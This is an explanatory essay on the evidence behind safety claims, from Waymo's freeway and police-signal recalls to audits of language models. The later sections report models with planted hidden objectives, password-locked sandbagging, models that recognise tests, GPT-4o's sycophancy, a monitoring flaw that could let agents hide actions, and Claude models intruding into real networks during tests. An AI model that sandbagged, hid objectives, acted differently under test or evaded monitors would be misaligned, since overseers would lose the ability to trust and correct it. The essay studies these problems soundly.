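Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars again entered closed lanes. On 6 November Waymo limited where its cars could go, but three more entered closed lanes on the 9th, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway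 trips in its other markets.

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had no final repair, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

Road crews can arrange cones, trucks and signs in countless ways, so a repair that works on the recorded incidents may fail on the next layout. After the June recall, Koopman questioned in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* how well Waymo checked its quick repairs. He also wondered whether a move towards training the whole driving system as one network had made faults harder to fix. The November incidents strengthen his criticism of the checks. His suggestion about the network is speculative but plausible, because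 engineers cannot correct a learned rule by editing a line of code.

### The officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall the same day for a fault that had caused a collision. On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

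The software recognised the officer's signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view. It would have passed a test in which the officer stayed visible. To expose the fault, a tester would have had to hide the officer after the signal and make the junction look empty.

Waymo sent out a repair between mid-September and 6 November. It has linked only this one collision to the fault, so a month without another such collision is very weak evidence that the repair works.

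### Evidence from earlier versions

Calculations like RAND's assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same while the miles add up. Lorenzo Strigini, who with Littlewood had calculated what a long run without failure is worth, makes this point in a message quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo changes both. Its 271 million miles combine many software releases, and the evidence from one release applies to the next only if the update has not made things worse:

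new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of failures that the update introduces.

As with any repaired program, the record from before an update doesn't measure the faults the update adds. Suppose a new release drives a million miles without an injury crash caused by the update. By the rule of three, the update could still be adding up to three such crashes per million miles, more than four times Waymo's existing rate of 0.67. Bringing that limit down to 0.67 would take 4.5 million miles without such a crash. To claim a smaller added risk on the day of release, Waymo has to assume that its simulations and road tests would have exposed any serious new fault, or that the change was too small to matter. Small changes can cause failures, as in the August 2025 release, where new predictions caused a failure in a feature that had worked acceptably before.

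Waymo defends combining the releases because researchers often do the same with emergency braking systems from different manufacturers, and because splitting the data leaves fewer crashes to compare. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the effect of the cars so far. Waymo accepts that the safety of a new release is a separate question, which it answers with tests before release and a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

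A single release can still provide useful evidence. Waymo's August 2025 software was in wide use for about eight weeks and drove roughly 16 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 60 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's usual rate implies 11. That difference would be enough to confirm a large reduction in injuries for one version, although the same version was also driving past stopped school buses.

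A change in use can also make old evidence irrelevant. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so the 82% figure was not direct evidence of safety on them. The figure also comes from cities with hardly any snow.

### What regulators approve, and what they rely on

Airliner software must satisfy regulators before it carries passengers, whereas vehicle manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve new vehicle technology in advance, but it investigates possible defects afterwards.

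California does more beforehand. Its DMV issues permits and approves where and in what conditions the cars may drive. In November 2025 it extended Waymo's area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state's Public Utilities Commission also reviews how the company protects passengers. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asks the commission to approve an updated safety plan for the larger area.

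Once the cars are on the road, regulators depend heavily on the company's own reports. Since 2021 NHTSA has required operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including minor contacts. That requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without touching anything, and schools documented many of those cases in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo also decides when to treat a software update as a recall. It finished repairing the school-bus fault two weeks before it decided to issue a recall.

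Regulators can also limit where the cars drive until a repair is ready. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV impose such limits on a particular fleet and police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. Restrictions are quick to impose and do not require anyone to understand the fault. Waymo restricted its own service in May 2026, pausing it in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

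The DMV will review the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has not published a numerical threshold for that evidence. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, all with the software it plans to use.

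## Language models: what audits find and what they cannot exclude

Waymo can count its cars' crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no comparable figure for a model that people use to plan holidays, write software and talk about suicidal thoughts. Developers and outside evaluators therefore audit the models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour.

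### How auditors examine a model

Most audits include test questions, and people or another model score the answers. The scores can depend on small choices, such as the arrangement of the answer options. A test can also measure the wrong thing. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports an example from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user in a crisis.

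In *adversarial testing*, or red teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They often work up to a harmful request gradually, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

Auditors with access to the network itself can study its *activations*, the numbers its units produce while computing an answer. They can train a *probe*, a simple formula that uses these numbers to classify answers, for example as honest or dishonest. They can also alter the activations and see how the answers change.

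Auditors may also review the developer's records. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It read an unredacted version of the company's risk report and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

### Rare behaviour and millions of users

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of ten million. The chance that a test of 10,000 typical conversations includes at least one such answer is

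1 − (1 − 10^−7)^10,000 ≈ 0.001.

The model would pass 999 out of 1,000 such tests. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025. If each had only one conversation a week, the dangerous answer would appear about 50 times a week.

By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million conversations without a dangerous answer to support the claim that such answers occur less than once in ten million conversations. Computers can generate that many, but other computers would also have to check them, and the count would be worthless if the checks missed this kind of answer.

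Adversarial testing can find a rare behaviour much sooner. If testers find a type of conversation in which the dangerous answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give them a 95% chance of seeing it. But they have to think of that type of conversation first. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of testing would detect.

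### Searching for a planted fault

When an audit finds nothing, it is hard to know whether it missed something. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting a fault in a model and asking others to look for it.

Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a second network that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and trained it not to reveal this. The model also began to exploit the biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score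 highly, as well as individual habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams analysed activations, searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing information. For example, they had it write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to hide the objective only when writing the chatbot's side.

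The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it concerns a single model that did contain something hidden, so a team was not penalized for being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including harmless models. *Sandbagging* means that a model conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless oddities that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

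After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three normal models. With another 80 person-hours and the freedom to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Coin tosses would have classified two and a half correctly on average. Taylor and colleagues stress that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. The saboteurs had also trained the concealment in directly, which may make it harder to find than a fault that arises by accident.

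Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a model, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditing agent could use | Successful runs |
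|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

More evidence did not always help the agent. When it could also read summaries of test conversations that another tool had run, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise.

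Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it, as the 2025 model had. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Auditors looking for an unknown fault do not know how it arose, so they cannot tell which success rate applies.

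### When a model recognises a test

Auditors usually assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Berglund and colleagues in which leading models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. This does not show that a model makes the distinction while answering.

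*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six models for signs that they can tell tests from real use. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe might only be picking up a difference in writing style, so the result does not show that the models act on the distinction.

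The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. In a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the effect of test awareness varied between models in size and direction. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with public weights.

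A few recognised tests do little harm, but a high proportion makes a pass much less informative. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises no tests, the chance that it passes 1,000 of them is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, only 100 can reveal anything, and its chance of passing them all rises to 0.99^100 ≈ 37%. If it recognises every test, it will pass however many the auditor runs.

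Altering a model's activations may help auditors when the model can tell it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Auditors would need access to the network's internals to do this, and in practice they cannot check the adjustment against real use as easily as the researchers could, because they do not know what behaviour to expect. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

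### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low" in high-stakes settings. Its previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity writer's commentary.

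Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment.

METR's staff reviewed the section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Reassurance based on a lack of ability will not last if developers keep making models more capable, whereas good behaviour or a reliable safeguard might carry over to a model's successor.

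They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second doubt matters more than the agreement about the rating. Suppose the chance of high risk was 10% before the report. By the same arithmetic as for the security chips, a low rating reduces it to about 1% if the methods would miss a high risk one time in ten, but only to about 8% if they would miss it eight times in ten.

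The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question its reasoning but could not look for evidence it had omitted. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review before publication.

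Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, that they may have stronger hidden abilities, and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. It gives four lines of evidence for its claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Each line on its own supports no more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

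Combining several moderate pieces of evidence is reasonable, but together they provide strong support only if they would not all be wrong in the same way, as the evaluations of Infineon's chips were. Two of Anthropic's four lines of evidence are experience with earlier models and tests of the new ones. If both generations of models behaved well only when they recognised a test, both lines would be wrong for the same reason.

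METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a related assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from the published version, so most readers cannot judge how well the data support METR's findings.

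Auditors also lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.

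### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Review can miss a fault that is neither rare nor hidden. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

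OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The company then checked the combined model in several ways:

- Standard test sets, including tests of behaviour, generally gave good results.
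- Safety tests looked mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unfavourable impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update.

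Because people often enjoy flattery, a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the faulty version. The trial measured whether users liked the answers, but OpenAI also wanted answers that were good for users. In ordinary software, this would be called a failure of validation.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

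OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. The programmer Simon Willison had found the company's first statement thin. He compared the second statement to a good report on a computer outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025).

### Why retraining is not like editing code

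Changing a line of ordinary code can affect distant parts of the program, as lengthening a delay did in the Shuttle's software, but programmers can trace which parts depend on that line. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, comes from the same billions of weights as all its other behaviour.

A very simple model shows how a repair can spread. Suppose that it decides how much praise to give by multiplying two features of a message by two weights and adding the results. The first feature is 1 if users show their own work, and the second is 1 if they ask for an opinion. A message a then gets the praise score w·a. To change that score by δ with the smallest possible change in the weights, training also changes the score of any other message b by

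δ (a·b) / (a·a).

Developers want the model to give less praise when people show their own work and ask for an opinion, so a = (1, 1) and δ = −1. Someone who asks for an opinion of a novel they didn't write sends b = (0, 1). The score for that message falls by a half, so the model unintentionally becomes harsher about novels too. A real network is far more complicated, but a small training step affects similar inputs in much the same way. Developers can add examples of behaviour that should stay the same, but only for behaviour they think to protect.

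Training can also remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess to planted behaviours, and the models then confessed much less often but still showed the behaviours. Taylor and colleagues warn that a shallow attempt to make a model unlearn a dangerous ability might only teach it to underperform. Their sandbagging models returned to full performance after training on a single correct example. This method did not reliably show which models were sandbagging, because models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too.

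Because GPT-4o ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, the company could avoid some of these difficulties by going back to an earlier version, as Airbus did with the A320's software. A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a better version, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed of the GPT-4o episode that nobody could have rolled back an open model. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model, and so may recover an ability that its developer had concealed but not removed.

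### Faults that audits have found

An audit can be worthwhile even if it misses many faults. In the AuditBench experiment, a small AI model with the best tool identified the planted behaviour in 58% of its runs. If audits of real models did as well and developers could repair what the audits found, more than half of these faults would never reach users.

Outside auditors have found serious weaknesses in working systems. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

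Even preparing for an outside audit can expose something that a company's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

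Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first scan, but four known cases are a small test. If the method caught only 47% of such incidents, it would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike, and the method could miss more incidents of other kinds.

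Ryan reports that Anthropic has made its testing environments more secure since the incidents and has stopped running many tests that give models internet access. These measures should lower the risk even if the search missed something.

Companies still largely determine how much outsiders can check. Anthropic says it is giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, but Mother Jones notes that such arrangements fall far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.
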